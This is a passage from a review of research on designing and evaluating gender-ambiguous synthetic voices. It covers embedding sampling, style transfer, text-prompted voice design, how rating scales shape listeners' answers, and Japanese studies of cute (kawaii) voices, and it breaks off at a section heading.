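The score is high only where men and women are both common and about equally so. If both densities are 0.2 at some point, the score is 0.04 / 0.2, or 0.2. If the densities are 0.4 and 0.1, the score falls to 0.01 / 0.4, or 0.025, because one gender dominates. If both are 0.01, the score is only 0.01, because hardly any speakers are nearby.

The high scores formed a ridge across the map. Markopoulos and colleagues marked ten evenly spaced points along it and used five. Each point fixed only two of the 256 values in an embedding, so the researchers filled in the rest in two ways. The first method used the average values of all speakers. The second averaged the values of the nearest man and the nearest woman on the map, weighted so that a speaker half as far away as the other counted twice as much. This produced ten new voices. For comparison, the researchers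 made an eleventh by averaging the embeddings of all 1,196 speakers.

The analysis covered 15,432 gender ratings from 114 listeners across all five languages. The scale ran from "certainly male" to "certainly female", with "neither male nor female (ambiguous)" in the middle. The simple average of all speakers came close to ambiguous but leaned male. Five of the ten sampled voices came closer to the middle than the average did. Of the others, three sounded probably or certainly male and one probably female. The order of the voices from most male to most female was nearly the same in every language, and for male and female listeners.

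A developer still has to listen to the results of this method before choosing a voice. In two cases, a pair of voices from the same point on the map differed in perceived gender. The voices in each pair shared their first two values and differed only in the rest, so the other dimensions must have contained some information about gender.

In German, Spanish and French, listeners rated the naturalness of the two most ambiguous voices between 3.0 and 3.6 out of 5, similar to the simple average of all speakers. Recordings of real people scored 4.7 to 4.9. Two of the sampled voices that sounded male tended to score slightly higher than the ambiguous ones. Markopoulos and colleagues suggest that listeners marked the ambiguous voices down because such voices were unfamiliar.

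The network may also have produced poorer speech for embeddings unlike those in its training data. In *Interpolating Speaker Identities for Synthetic Voice Generation* (2025), Francis, Gustafsson and Székely found evidence of such an effect in XTTS, a zero-shot system, meaning it can imitate a new speaker from a few seconds of audio without further training. They blended every pair among 20 speakers in seven proportions. When few training speakers resembled a blend, the output was less faithful to the intended voice and varied more from one sentence to the next. The researchers measured this by computer rather than with listeners, and they blended speakers of any gender. Still, the result suggests a difficulty for ambiguous voices, since most training collections include few speakers with such voices.

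### Joining a feminine delivery to a male timbre

Pitch shifting and averaging are not designed to control speaking style, which includes speed, pauses and intonation. Koutsogiannaki, Mc Dowall and Agiomyrgiannakis (2024), in *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices*, argued that earlier developers had overlooked speaking style. They took the idea of changing it from research on non-binary speakers, some of whom combine a narrow pitch range, which listeners associate with men, with rising sentence endings, which listeners associate with women.

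Their method uses voice conversion, which takes a recording of one person and replaces the timbre with someone else's while keeping the delivery. They had a female TTS voice called Bella read five transport announcements, then converted the recordings to the timbre of two male voices, James and Taylor. They raised the pitch by four semitones for James and three for Taylor, to bring both close to 170 Hz. For comparison, they had James and Taylor read the same announcements in their own style and raised the pitch by the same amounts. Any difference between the two versions should come from the delivery.

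Koutsogiannaki and colleagues defined a gender-ambiguous voice in two ways. The first definition is that a listener cannot classify the voice with certainty as male or female, and the second is that listeners as a group are equally likely to choose either. Earlier researchers had often confused these two kinds of ambiguity, uncertainty and disagreement, and the experiment measured both. The 35 listeners, of 16 nationalities, had to classify each voice as male or female. They then rated their confidence, how surprised they would be to learn that they were wrong, how feminine or masculine the voice sounded, and the sound quality. They heard the converted voices first and the pitch-shifted ones at least five days later.

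Bella's delivery changed how listeners classified the voices. They classified the pitch-shifted James much as they did ordinary male voices, but their answers for the converted James differed significantly from those for both male and female voices. The converted Taylor was also significantly more ambiguous than the pitch-shifted Taylor. Listeners' confidence and surprise did not differ between the two versions of either voice. The feminine delivery therefore increased ambiguity measured as disagreement, but did not detectably increase ambiguity measured as uncertainty. Koutsogiannaki and colleagues suspect that confidence ratings partly reflect how self-assured a listener is, and recommend against relying on them alone.

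The experiment has two weaknesses. The second definition requires a voice to divide listeners evenly, and a voice that differs from both male and female voices does not necessarily do that. Voice conversion may also have carried over some of Bella's timbre along with her delivery, in which case the voices differed in more than style.

The choice of male voice also mattered. The pitch-shifted Taylor did not differ significantly from the converted James on any measure. Taylor had the higher natural pitch, and some listeners had found his unaltered voice only fairly masculine. Koutsogiannaki and colleagues expect deeper voices to need larger pitch shifts, which would lower sound quality.

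### How the methods compare

| Method | What it changes | Ambiguity | Naturalness or quality | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch shifting (Dennler and colleagues) | Pitch, and formants with some software | Perceived gender changed for one of six voices | Realism of that voice did not change significantly | None |
| Averaging two embeddings (Székely and colleagues) | Timbre and typical pitch | 2.7 on a scale from 1 (female) to 5 (male) | Not rated | 9.8 hours from each of two people |
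| Sampling an embedding space (Markopoulos and colleagues) | The whole speaker identity | Five of ten voices were more ambiguous than a simple average | 3.0 to 3.6 out of 5 for the two most ambiguous, in three languages | 1,391 hours from 1,196 people |
| Style transfer (Koutsogiannaki and colleagues) | Delivery and pitch of a male voice | Classified less consistently as male than after pitch shifting alone | 3.8 out of 5 | 20 minutes from the male speaker, plus a female voice |

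The scores come from different questions and listeners, so they can't be used to rank the methods. De Cet and colleagues made a better comparison by having the same listeners rate Can_1, Can_2 and Sam, and they rated all three about equally ambiguous. Can_1 was Polly's Kendra voice with its pitch lowered to about 135 Hz, Can_2 came from averaged embeddings, and Sam was a new TTS voice that its makers developed with non-binary listeners.

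A simple pitch shift can therefore match more elaborate methods, but Kendra was the only one of six Polly voices whose perceived gender Dennler and colleagues could change significantly. Among the more elaborate methods, averaging with pitch control lets a voice speak expressively without losing its ambiguity, and sampling provides a choice of voices that work in several languages.

### Voices designed from a text description

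The systems of 2022 to 2024 required a developer to train a network or process recordings. With several current systems, a user can get a new voice by typing a description such as "a calm voice, neither male nor female".

These text-to-voice systems learn from recordings paired with written descriptions. For *VoiceDesigner*, Hai, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) collected 56,165 hours of English speech and labelled each clip with the speaker's age and gender and with features such as pitch and speaking rate. When a recording came without information about the speaker, another program estimated age and gender from the sound. A language model helped turn the labels into varied sentences. The system then learned to turn random noise into speech that matched both a transcript and a description. A system trained this way can learn what "gender-neutral" means only if enough recordings are described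 that way, and the automatic labels may class ambiguous voices as "male" or "female".

*VoiceDesigner* is also meant for films and games. To get voices for dragons, demons and robots, the researchers shifted the pitch and formants of ordinary recordings and added the results to the training data. The same technique could also supply examples of ambiguous human voices.

Companies that sell synthetic voices already advertise gender-ambiguous ones. ElevenLabs gives "male, female, gender-neutral" as example keywords for gender in its Voice Design tool, which generates three voices to choose from for each description. The company's help page, *What is Voice Design?*, calls the tool experimental and recommends professional clones of real voices for the highest quality. Resemble AI's *How to Prompt* suggests "androgynous" and "non-binary" as descriptions. "Non-binary" is an odd instruction for a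 speech model because it names an identity that has no particular sound.

Ready-made voices offer less choice. For *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026), researchers searched ElevenLabs' voice library with adjectives such as "flirty" and "informative" and found only voices labelled female or male. For *RealityTest* (2026), one researcher sorted ten preset voices of an OpenAI speech model by ear, classing six as female, three as male and one, Echo, as "neural", which may be a misprint for "neutral". Other listeners might sort the voices differently.

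Leaving gender out of the instruction given to a speech model does not reliably produce an ambiguous voice. Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, tested four versions of Parler-TTS, an open text-to-speech system. The models tended towards one gender even when the instruction was "Act like a person" or when there was no instruction. Kuan and Lee also generated 500 samples for each of 109 occupations, and the voices often followed stereotypes, with more female voices for nurses and more male voices for mechanics. Adding "paying attention to diversity" to the instruction reduced the imbalance for some occupations and models, but increased or reversed it for others.

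Kuan and Lee measured gender with a program that could label voices only as "male" or "female", so their experiment could not detect an ambiguous voice. They also aimed to balance male and female voices across the system's output rather than to make each voice ambiguous. A system that produces 250 male and 250 female voices is balanced, even if every voice sounds clearly gendered.

Companies invite users to request voices with keywords such as "gender-neutral" or "androgynous", but no one appears to have published a listening test of whether the resulting voices sound ambiguous. *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* (Hope, Francis and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current systems are technically able to make voices outside the male-female binary, through written descriptions, blending or cloning. It adds that the controls often depend on stereotyped or gendered words.

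Cloning avoids the need for such words, because the user supplies a recording of a suitable speaker. It suits a developer who has found someone with an ambiguous voice, as the makers of Q did. Székely and Hope went further and trained a set of TTS voices on 14 gender-expansive speakers. Some zero-shot systems preserve what is distinctive about such a voice better than others. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to rate from 0 to 100 how closely clones from six systems resembled the original speakers. The researchers compared four gender-expansive speakers with four from a collection that they assumed to be mostly cisgender.

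Three of the six systems did better with the gender-expansive speakers. The best of them, F5-TTS, scored 75 for those speakers and 68 for the others. Two systems did worse, and by wider margins. LinaSpeech scored 40 for the gender-expansive speakers and 59 for the others, and XTTS, the system used in the blending experiment, scored 43 and 55. The sixth system showed no significant difference. Each group had only four speakers, so the results may partly reflect those individuals. The researchers suggest that F5-TTS benefited from training on spontaneous speech, which is more varied than the read speech used to train the two weakest systems.

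Francis, Netzorg and colleagues also compared the listeners' ratings with automatic measures that developers use in place of listening tests. For XTTS, two of three measures of speaker similarity showed no difference between the groups, and the third scored the gender-expansive speakers slightly better, although listeners had rated their clones clearly worse. A program that predicts speech-quality ratings gave the gender-expansive voices lower scores in all six systems, while a second program showed no significant difference in four systems and gave the gender-expansive voices higher scores in the other two. A developer who relied on these measures alone could easily choose a system that listeners would rate poorly for such voices.

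## Do listeners hear these voices as ambiguous, or do they pick a gender?

Developers usually report how ambiguous a voice is as an average rating, such as the 2.7 out of 5 for the voice that Székely and colleagues made by averaging two speakers. An average near the middle of the scale could mean that each listener hears something in between, or that some hear a man and others hear a woman. In the second case, listeners are still assigning the voice a gender, which matters to a designer who hopes that users will not gender an assistant.

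The ratings below are invented to illustrate the problem. In each row, ten listeners rate a voice from 1 (male) to 5 (female).

| What the listeners hear (invented data) | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears something in between | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Half hear a man and half a woman | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Most lean one way, few are sure | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

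The mean is the same in every row, but the standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from the mean, varies. The first row contains only individual uncertainty, the second only disagreement, and the third a mixture of the two. Readers can't tell these three cases apart if a researcher publishes only the mean.

### An assistant called Kim

Mooshammer and Etzrodt studied how people hear an acoustically ambiguous assistant. They made a male, a female and an ambiguous voice by adjusting the pitch and formants of a single German text-to-speech voice, and chose the final versions after a pretest. Using one source voice prevented differences in speaking style between speakers from affecting the comparison. The 343 participants each tried out a supposed new assistant called Kim, a name that Germans give to both girls and boys. Kim told them a fact about aeroplanes (a stereotypically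 male topic), love (stereotypically female) or penguins (neutral). Each participant heard only one of the nine combinations of voice and topic.

Participants then rated the gender of the voice from 1 (male) to 5 (female), with 3 meaning "neither/I cannot judge". The male voice averaged 1.22 and the female voice 4.90, and about 90% of their listeners chose an endpoint of the scale. The ambiguous voice averaged 2.82, close to the middle, but only 20% of its 113 listeners chose the midpoint, while 46% answered on the male side and 34% on the female side. The larger male share is consistent with the masculine default, but with so few listeners the difference could easily be due to chance.

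The standard deviation for the ambiguous voice was 1.26. It would have been 1.41 if listeners had chosen all five answers equally often, and about 2 if they had split between the two endpoints. The real answers were therefore most like the third row of the invented table. More than half of the listeners chose "rather male" or "rather female", and only about a quarter chose an endpoint.

Mooshammer and Etzrodt conclude that most people try to fit an ambiguous voice into the gender categories they already have, and that only some hear it as ambiguous. This may undercount the listeners who heard some ambiguity. Those who answered "rather female" leaned towards a gender but avoided the endpoint that nearly everyone used for the female voice, which suggests, as Mooshammer and Etzrodt accept, that they noticed something unusual. The midpoint of the scale is as hard to interpret here as it was in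 the survey about Q.

Bryant and colleagues, whom Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite, found different proportions when they gave the humanoid robot Pepper a voice meant to be ambiguous. Of 50 participants, 64% judged the robot male and 30% neither male nor female. But they varied only the voice's pitch and not its formants, so it may have sounded male to begin with. Participants were also judging a robot with a body rather than a voice alone.

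### Does the topic give the voice a gender?

Sutton argued that an ambiguous voice might take on the gender of whatever it talks about. Mooshammer and Etzrodt tested this by assigning topics, which made no significant difference to the voice's perceived gender (p = 0.36). But they also asked participants how male or female the topic seemed, and those answers did predict the voice's perceived gender (p = 0.008), accounting for about 12% of the variation. Participants who thought the topic was female rated the voice about two points closer to "female" than those who thought it was male.

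Mooshammer and Etzrodt take this as support for Sutton, and infer that the topic has an indirect effect, through the gender each listener associates with it. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because they could randomly assign the topics but not how participants perceived them, and participants rated the topic after hearing the voice. Hearing Kim as a woman may have led someone to find the topic more feminine. Some participants may also have favored the same side of both rating scales.

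Finding no effect of the assigned topic does not refute Sutton either. Participants saw the topics as only mildly gendered, rating aeroplanes 2.4 and love 3.6 on average on the five-point scale. If each one-point difference in a topic's perceived gender shifted the voice's rating by half a point, as the two-point difference implies, switching from aeroplanes to love would shift the rating by about 0.6 points. With fewer than 40 listeners per topic, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a shift of that size.

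There is some separate evidence that words affect the gender people hear. In *Effects of Linguistic Context and Intonation on Vocal Gender Perception*, Daşdöğen, Abramson and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 women and men, four of them transgender women, and made nonsense versions of their speech by reordering its sounds while keeping the melody. Listeners were less accurate and less confident about the speakers' gender in the nonsense versions. The original recordings were spontaneous answers, so some speakers may have revealed their gender by what they said. The study also had only six listeners.

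The other factors in the Kim experiment had little effect on how listeners heard the ambiguous voice. Men and women heard it alike. Participants' own gender stereotypes also made no difference. Mooshammer and Etzrodt measured these by asking which partner in a heterosexual couple should do things like decorate the house or propose marriage. Older listeners heard the voice as slightly more female, which put their ratings nearer the middle, but this effect only just reached significance (p = 0.048). Participants were 30 on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about old people.

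The survey also let listeners give their own gender as "diverse", but nobody in the final sample did, so its finding on listeners' gender covers only men and women.

### Listeners with a third category

For *Gender expansive listeners utilize a non-binary, multidimensional conception of gender* (2021), Hope and Lilley recruited listeners of all genders. The paper analyses more fully an experiment they first reported in 2020, in which formants mattered most. They trained speech models on 20 men, on 20 women and on all 40 together, modelling vocal tract and intonation separately, and recombined the parts into seven voices. All seven had an average pitch of 144 Hz. Three had a neutral vocal tract, derived from all 40 speakers, and the other four had a male or female one.

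Listeners rated every voice from 0 to 100 on three scales: femininity, masculinity, and "something other than masculinity or femininity". Separate scales distinguish a voice that sounds both masculine and feminine, which might score 70 on both, from one that sounds like neither, which might score 10 on both. A single scale from masculine to feminine would place both voices in the middle. Listeners then heard each voice once more and ticked as many labels as they liked from "man", "woman", "non-binary", "agender" (having no gender) and "genderfluid" (having a gender that changes).

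Across all listeners, the voices with a neutral vocal tract scored highest on the "other" scale. The vocal tract explained 18% to 49% of the variation in answers, depending on the question, while intonation explained 3% to 4%.

The 28 cisgender listeners chose the ends of the scales more often than the 19 gender-expansive listeners did. Cisgender listeners gave 279 ratings of exactly 0 or 100, about ten each, while gender-expansive listeners gave 67, or three to four each. Hope and Lilley had excluded one gender-expansive person who left questions unanswered and rated every voice 0 or 100. This widened the gap, but including that person would have raised the gender-expansive average to no more than about six. When rating their own gender, cisgender listeners answered 0 or 100 a total of 77 times, and gender-expansive listeners did so twice.

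The twelve non-binary listeners always ticked "non-binary" for the voices with a neutral vocal tract. They were also more likely than other listeners to tick "man" for a male vocal tract and "woman" for a female one. Hope and Lilley suggest that these listeners have a third category of voice, as distinct to them as "man" and "woman", much as someone who learns a second language acquires a category for a new sound.

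If that is right, non-binary listeners pick non-binary as the voice's gender, so neither of the two accounts at the start of this section describes what they do. A voice whose gender seems uncertain to a cisgender listener may sound clearly non-binary to them.

The evidence for a third category is suggestive but weak. Listeners could tick several labels, so people who simply ticked more boxes would have chosen both "non-binary" and "man" more often. Non-binary people are also more familiar with the label "non-binary", so they are more likely to think of it as an answer, whatever they hear. Hope and Lilley fitted 88 separate statistical models, one for each pairing of 11 measures of listeners' identity with eight kinds of answer, so some apparent effects will be due to chance. The unanimous labelling by non-binary listeners is too striking to be due to chance, but it comes from only 12 people.

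Later studies disagree on whether listeners' own gender identity affects how they hear these voices. Rosi and McGettigan found one further study, from Brazil, in which transgender and non-binary listeners heard voices differently from cisgender ones, and three in which the groups gave similar ratings. None of those three included an "other" scale or a non-binary label, the options on which non-binary listeners in Hope and Lilley's experiment differed most from other listeners. The missing options may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because the Brazilian researchers found their difference on an ordinary scale from masculine to feminine.

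### How the question shapes the answer

The wording of a scale can make the same voice look more or less ambiguous. Houle, Goudelias and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Anchor Term on Auditory-Perceptual Ratings of Feminine and Masculine Speakers*, gave each listener in their study of spoken and whispered words one of five rating scales. The scales ran:

- from "very female" to "very male"
- from "feminine" to "masculine"
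- from "feminine female" to "masculine male"
- from "very feminine" to "not at all feminine"
- from "very masculine" to "not at all masculine"

Ratings were closest to the middle on the scale from "feminine" to "masculine" and most extreme on the scale from "feminine female" to "masculine male". In *Study shows how people perceive gender through speech*, a 2022 New York University announcement, Houle suggests that people see "female" and "male" as the only two categories, but see "feminine" and "masculine" as less binary. For example, a man can have a feminine voice.

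The effect of scale wording may not be general. Quinn and colleagues, whose study Rosi and McGettigan reviewed, found no difference between "male–female" and "masculine–feminine" scales. Neither team used synthetic voices designed to be ambiguous. Wording might matter more for those voices because their sound gives listeners fewer cues to gender. Until someone tests that, it is risky to compare developers' average ratings if their scales used different words.

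Studies of synthetic voices have measured perceived gender in different ways. In *Audio Matters Too* (2022), a study of voices for customisable avatars, listeners rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a speaker sounded stereotypically male and, separately, stereotypically female. For *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), researchers chose an ambiguous voice partly by asking people to name the assistant and having two coders judge whether each name suggested a gender. A masculine voice raised by two semitones received gender-ambiguous names 66.7% of the time, and a feminine voice lowered by three semitones received them 62.5% of the time. The researchers used the raised masculine voice, although the difference was tiny.

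| Study | What listeners answered | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mooshammer and Etzrodt | One scale, from male (1) to female (5) | Whether a 3 means "neither" or "I can't tell" |
| Markopoulos and colleagues | One scale, from "certainly male" to "certainly female" | Whether "probably male" describes the voice or the listener's doubt |
| Koutsogiannaki and colleagues | "Male" or "female", then confidence and femininity | Whether listeners would have assigned a gender without having to |
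| *Audio Matters Too* | Two scales, "sounds male" and "sounds female" | Whether two low scores mean an unclear gender or none |
| Hope and Lilley | Three scales, then any of five labels | Whether "other" means in between or something separate |
| *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* | A name for the assistant, and a five-point scale | Whether a neutral name reflects the voice or seems right for a machine |

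The scale that Markopoulos and colleagues used combines two questions, how sure the listener is of the speaker's gender and how masculine or feminine the voice sounds. A listener who is sure of hearing a man with a rather feminine voice has to answer "certainly male", while a listener who hears an ordinary male voice over a bad connection may answer "probably male". The first voice then gets the more extreme rating, even though it is acoustically closer to the middle.

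Researchers disagree about how to ask listeners about a voice's gender. Mooshammer and Etzrodt want graded scales, because the categories "male", "female" and "ambiguous" would have hidden the slight leanings of most of their listeners. They cite 1995 research by Mullennix and colleagues, in which people offered the categories "male", "female" and "other" assigned ambiguous voices a definite gender, while ratings on a graded scale showed ambiguity. Koutsogiannaki and colleagues want a forced choice between male and female alongside any scale of certainty, because their listeners reported some doubt even about ordinary male and female voices.

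The two proposals are compatible because they measure different things. A forced choice shows whether listeners disagree, but not whether anyone heard neither gender, because it does not allow that answer. A graded scale can pick up individual uncertainty if researchers publish the whole distribution. Asking both questions, as Koutsogiannaki and colleagues did, is more informative than asking either alone.

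People tend to hear a neutral voice as more feminine after a run of masculine voices, and as more masculine after a run of feminine ones. Most tests of synthetic voices play several in a row, including clearly male and female ones, so the result for an ambiguous voice depends partly on which voices came before it. This applies to De Cet and colleagues' test, in which 180 people rated six ambiguous voices. Mooshammer and Etzrodt avoided the problem by playing each person a single voice.

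A more basic problem is that all these scales make people think about gender. Koutsogiannaki and colleagues think listeners are very unlikely to question a voice's gender unless asked, and they believe, as Sutton does, that people assign one automatically. If so, a middle rating may reflect second thoughts that a user of a real assistant would never have. But people may instead leave a machine's gender open until they have to answer a survey question about it. Fortunati and colleagues, cited by Mooshammer and Etzrodt, found that half of their participants talked about Amazon's Alexa without using any gendered language, and another 15% used neutral words such as "they". People who avoid "she" may still hear a woman, but these results suggest that gender is not always foremost in users' minds.

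### What changes once a listener assigns a gender

The gender listeners assign to a speaker affects how they interpret the speech. The clearest example is how they distinguish "s" from "sh", which is a lower-frequency hiss. Women on average produce both sounds at higher frequencies than men, partly because of anatomy and partly out of social habit, so a hiss of intermediate frequency could be a man's "s" or a woman's "sh". A listener has to know or guess the speaker's gender to tell which it is.

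*Social associations between voices and semantics affect word learning in voice-AI contexts* (Zellou, Rácz and Barreda, 2026) describes Strand's classic 1999 study. Listeners heard a gender-ambiguous voice, and the point at which they stopped hearing "sh" and started hearing "s" depended on whether they believed the speaker was a woman or a man. The usual explanation is that people first classify the speaker's gender and then compare each sound with what they expect from a speaker of that gender.

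Bouavichith, Calloway and colleagues, in *Perceptual influences of social and linguistic priming are bidirectional*, asked whether the word listeners hear also influences the gender they hear in the speaker. They synthesised six hisses, from a clear "sh" to a clear "s", and joined them to recordings of "-ack" to make a range from "shack" to "sack". They also shifted the pitch and formants of "-ack" in steps between male and female. They tracked the eyes of 25 students, assuming that people look at a picture of what they think they are hearing.

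In some trials, the students first saw a man's or a woman's face, then heard a word and looked at drawings of a shack and a sack. They looked more at the shack after seeing a woman's face, especially when the hiss was near the border between "sh" and "s". In other trials, they first saw one of the drawings and then had to look at the face of the person speaking. When the hiss was ambiguous, a drawing of a shack made them look more at the woman. This is consistent with the first result, because an intermediate hiss is high for "sh", which suggests a woman, and low for "s", which suggests a man.

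The words an ambiguous voice speaks could therefore influence which gender listeners hear, through their sounds as well as their meaning. The effect is probably small in practice, because it depends on a hiss that is itself ambiguous between "s" and "sh", and the rest of the sentence usually makes clear whether the word is "shack" or "sack". A designer can largely avoid it by giving the voice a distinct "s" and "sh".

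Similar effects occur with other sounds. *Auditory–visual integration of talker gender in vowel perception* (Johnson, D'Imperio and Strand, 1999) found that the gender of a face on a screen moved the boundary between the vowels of "hood" and "hud". This makes sense if people expect a man's vowels to have lower formants. *Perceptual Cue Weighting Is Influenced by the Listener's Gender and Subjective Evaluations* examined pairs of consonants such as "b" and "p", which English speakers distinguish largely by how soon the vocal folds start vibrating after the lips open. Listeners relied less on this timing after seeing a prototypical man's face. The researchers suggest that people allow for more overlap between the two consonants in men's speech, where the timing tends to be shorter.

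Listeners' beliefs about a speaker can be more specific than "man" or "woman". In a version of Strand's experiment, Jessee and Calder (2025), in *The Cisgender Listening Subject in Sociolinguistic Perception*, played a male and a female voice to 90 listeners and told half of them that the speakers were transgender. Listeners' answers suggested they expected a higher-pitched "s" from transgender women than from cisgender women. Those who did not personally know anyone transgender had a stronger expectation, and they also expected a lower "s" from transgender men than from cisgender men. Both groups heard the same recordings, so these differences came from what the listeners believed.

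Listeners also bring different expectations to a voice that nobody has described to them. In *Differences in Sibilant Perception between Gender Expansive and Cisgender Individuals*, Hope and Lilley (2023) found that gender-expansive and cisgender people classified "s" and "sh" differently, especially when they heard a synthetic voice the researchers had designed as non-binary. If non-binary listeners do have a third category of voice, they may also have learned which "s" to expect from it, while cisgender listeners have to rely on what they expect from men or women.

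Zellou and colleagues tested whether a voice's gender affects how well people learn words. In a mock language app called WordBot, text-to-speech voices taught people 16 invented words. Some learners heard female voices teach words for things associated with women, such as lipstick and flowers, and male voices teach words for hammers and footballs. Others heard the reverse pairing and learned the words less well. The researchers then repeated the experiment after swapping average pitch and spectrum between the male and female voices, leaving intonation and pronunciation unchanged. With these voices, the pairing made less difference to learning. We would expect this if conflicting cues weaken listeners' impression of a voice's gender, but people may not hear voices with swapped cues as ambiguous.

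## What age, personality and background do listeners hear in a synthetic voice?

Listeners who hear a gender in a voice usually also infer the speaker's age, personality and background. This makes ambiguous voices harder to design, because changing the pitch or formants to make gender less clear may also make a voice sound younger or less assertive.

Much of the research on age in ambiguous computer voices comes from Japanese studies of kawaii, a kind of cuteness that also suggests being small, weak and in need of protection. The psychologist Hiroshi Nittono explains kawaii in two layers. The biological layer is people's protective response to the large heads, big eyes and round shapes of young animals. The cultural layer includes *amae*, the wish to be loved by others, and a Japanese fondness for small things.

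On this theory, young voices should sound the most kawaii. However, Nittono found that smiling old people can seem kawaii too, and Japanese has a phrase, *otona-kawaii*, for cuteness in adults. Nittono worked mostly with pictures, and Katie Seaborn's group in Tokyo extended the idea to voices.

### Younger and older assistant voices

In *Can Voice Assistants Sound Cute?*, Seaborn, Nam and colleagues (2023) asked listeners to judge younger- and older-sounding Japanese TTS voices saying the Japanese for "How are you? Thank you. I love you." Listeners found the voices they heard as girlish or gender-ambiguous the most kawaii (cute), and also rated fluent, human-like voices highly.

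Listeners also heard the ambiguous voices as young, so the experiment could not show whether people found them kawaii because of their ambiguity, their apparent youth or both.

### Eighteen game characters

To separate age from gender, Seaborn, Nam and Rogers (2023) used voices from video games, where many characters are not human. For *Kawaii Game Vocalics*, they chose 18 characters from games popular in Japan and made a clip of about eight seconds for each. The 157 listeners heard the clips without pictures, rated how kawaii each voice was from 1 to 5, and chose an age group, from baby to older adult, or "ageless". For gender, they could answer "feminine", "masculine", "both" (which the researchers called ambiguous) or "neither" (neutral).

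The table groups the voices by the answers listeners gave most often.

| Gender heard | Age heard | Characters | Average kawaii rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | Child | Barbara, QiQi, Toadette | 3.8 |
| Feminine | Teenager | Edea, Peach, Ashley | 3.8 |
| Feminine | Adult | Ayaka, Zelda | 3.7 |
| Ambiguous | Child | Pikachu, Kirby, Jigglypuff, Baby Bowser, Inkling Girl | 3.4 |
| Ambiguous | Baby | Yoshi | 3.4 |
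| Masculine | Child | Young Link, Toad | 3.0 |
| Neutral | Ageless | Luma, Shizue | 2.7 |

Seaborn and colleagues conclude that kawaii is linked to youthfulness, but their figures support this only weakly. Among feminine voices, those heard as children, teenagers and adults scored about the same for kawaii. Across all 18 voices, teenage voices averaged 3.8, adult voices 3.7 and child voices 3.5. The child voices probably averaged lower because half of them were ambiguous and two were masculine, while every teenage and adult voice was feminine. The set contained no middle-aged or elderly voices, so it couldn't show whether young voices are more kawaii than old ones.

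Gender made a clearer difference. Among the voices heard as children, feminine ones had an average kawaii rating of 3.8, ambiguous ones 3.4 and masculine ones 3.0. The ambiguous voices ranged from Pikachu, at 4.2, to Inkling Girl, at 2.7, so ambiguity alone is a poor guide to how kawaii a voice is.

The two voices that seemed ageless got low kawaii ratings, but they were also the only two that seemed genderless, and both spoke gibberish. Listeners tended to give higher kawaii ratings to voices that sounded more human, so these two may have scored low because they sounded artificial, not because of their perceived age or gender.

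The averages also hide disagreement about gender. The researchers assigned each voice to one gender category and counted all 157 ratings under it. All of Kirby's ratings count under "ambiguous", although only 51% of listeners heard Kirby that way. Readers therefore cannot tell from these figures whether listeners who heard a voice as ambiguous found it more kawaii than those who heard a girl. For Pikachu, the published table gives 97% "ambiguous" answers but a median answer of "feminine", which cannot both be right. Both figures match those for Barbara in the row above, so they are probably a copying error.

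### Making a voice more kawaii

In *Super Kawaii Vocalics*, Mandai, Seaborn and colleagues (2025) then altered voices to see whether their kawaii ratings changed. They report 512 listeners across four tests. That total includes 261 people for the second test, but the detailed description of that test lists only 50, which would make the total 301.

In the first test, 50 people rated five TTS voices: a young woman, a girl, a boy, a grandmother and a grandfather. Each voice had five versions. One was unaltered, one had both pitch (F0) and formants raised by three semitones, one had both lowered by three semitones, and the other two had only the formants raised or lowered.

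Clips with a higher F0 were rated as more kawaii, with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. For the first formant (F1), the correlation was 0.74. Clips with a higher F0 or F1 also tended to sound younger. The second and third formants had no significant relationship with kawaii ratings or perceived age. AIP Publishing's *What Makes ‘Aegyo’ Speech So Cute?* (2026) reports that adults using *aegyo*, a Korean style of speech meant to sound cute, shorten the vocal tract, which raises the formants and makes them sound more childlike.

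The correlations do not show that raising a voice's pitch makes it more kawaii. The researchers never changed pitch without also changing the formants, so the effects of the two cannot be fully separated. The correlations also compare different speakers as well as different versions of one speaker, and a girl's voice is naturally higher than a grandfather's. The girl's voice averaged 4.4 out of 7 both before and after the researchers raised it. In the second test, the grandmother's and grandfather's voices averaged only about 2 even when raised by three semitones, compared with 3.2 to 3.6 for the three young voices. That test mainly compared three voice-shifting programs, and the choice of program made no significant difference to the kawaii ratings.

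For the third test, the team used one of those programs to raise all 18 game voices by three semitones. A group of 150 new listeners gave them an average kawaii rating of 3.30, slightly lower than the 3.44 the original voices received in 2023. Mandai and colleagues suspect that the software added noise to voices that game studios had already processed heavily. The test cannot show whether the higher pitch changed the age or gender people heard. The paper lists age and gender percentages beside the new ratings, but they match the 2023 figures for every character, so they evidently describe the original voices.

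In the last test, 51 people heard the game voices unaltered and raised by one, two and three semitones, this time with manual adjustments for each voice. For most of the 18 characters, the shifts made no significant difference to how kawaii they sounded. Toad sounded more kawaii at every step above the original, and Ayaka and Peach did so at two and three semitones. Edea and Pikachu sounded less kawaii at three semitones than at two.

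The paper's summary describes such results as "sweet spots", amounts of shift that suit a particular voice. The evidence for them is weak, and the researchers say in their discussion of the last test that they found none. With six possible comparisons for each of 18 characters, a few would reach significance by chance. Mandai and colleagues also suggest a ceiling effect, because voice actors had already made some characters as kawaii as they could be. That may explain why Pikachu did not improve, but Ayaka and Peach improved from high starting points, and Luma and Shizue did not improve despite having plenty of room to.

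Across all the clips in the last test, higher-pitched voices received lower kawaii ratings, the opposite of the result for TTS voices. Since raising a single character's pitch usually had little effect on the ratings, this correlation must come mostly from differences between characters.

Mandai and colleagues also state that the 2023 game study found genderless voices to be among the most kawaii, giving Pikachu as the example. The earlier table contradicts this, because it lists Pikachu as ambiguous and shows the two neutral voices among the three with the lowest ratings.

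### What game voices can show about assistants

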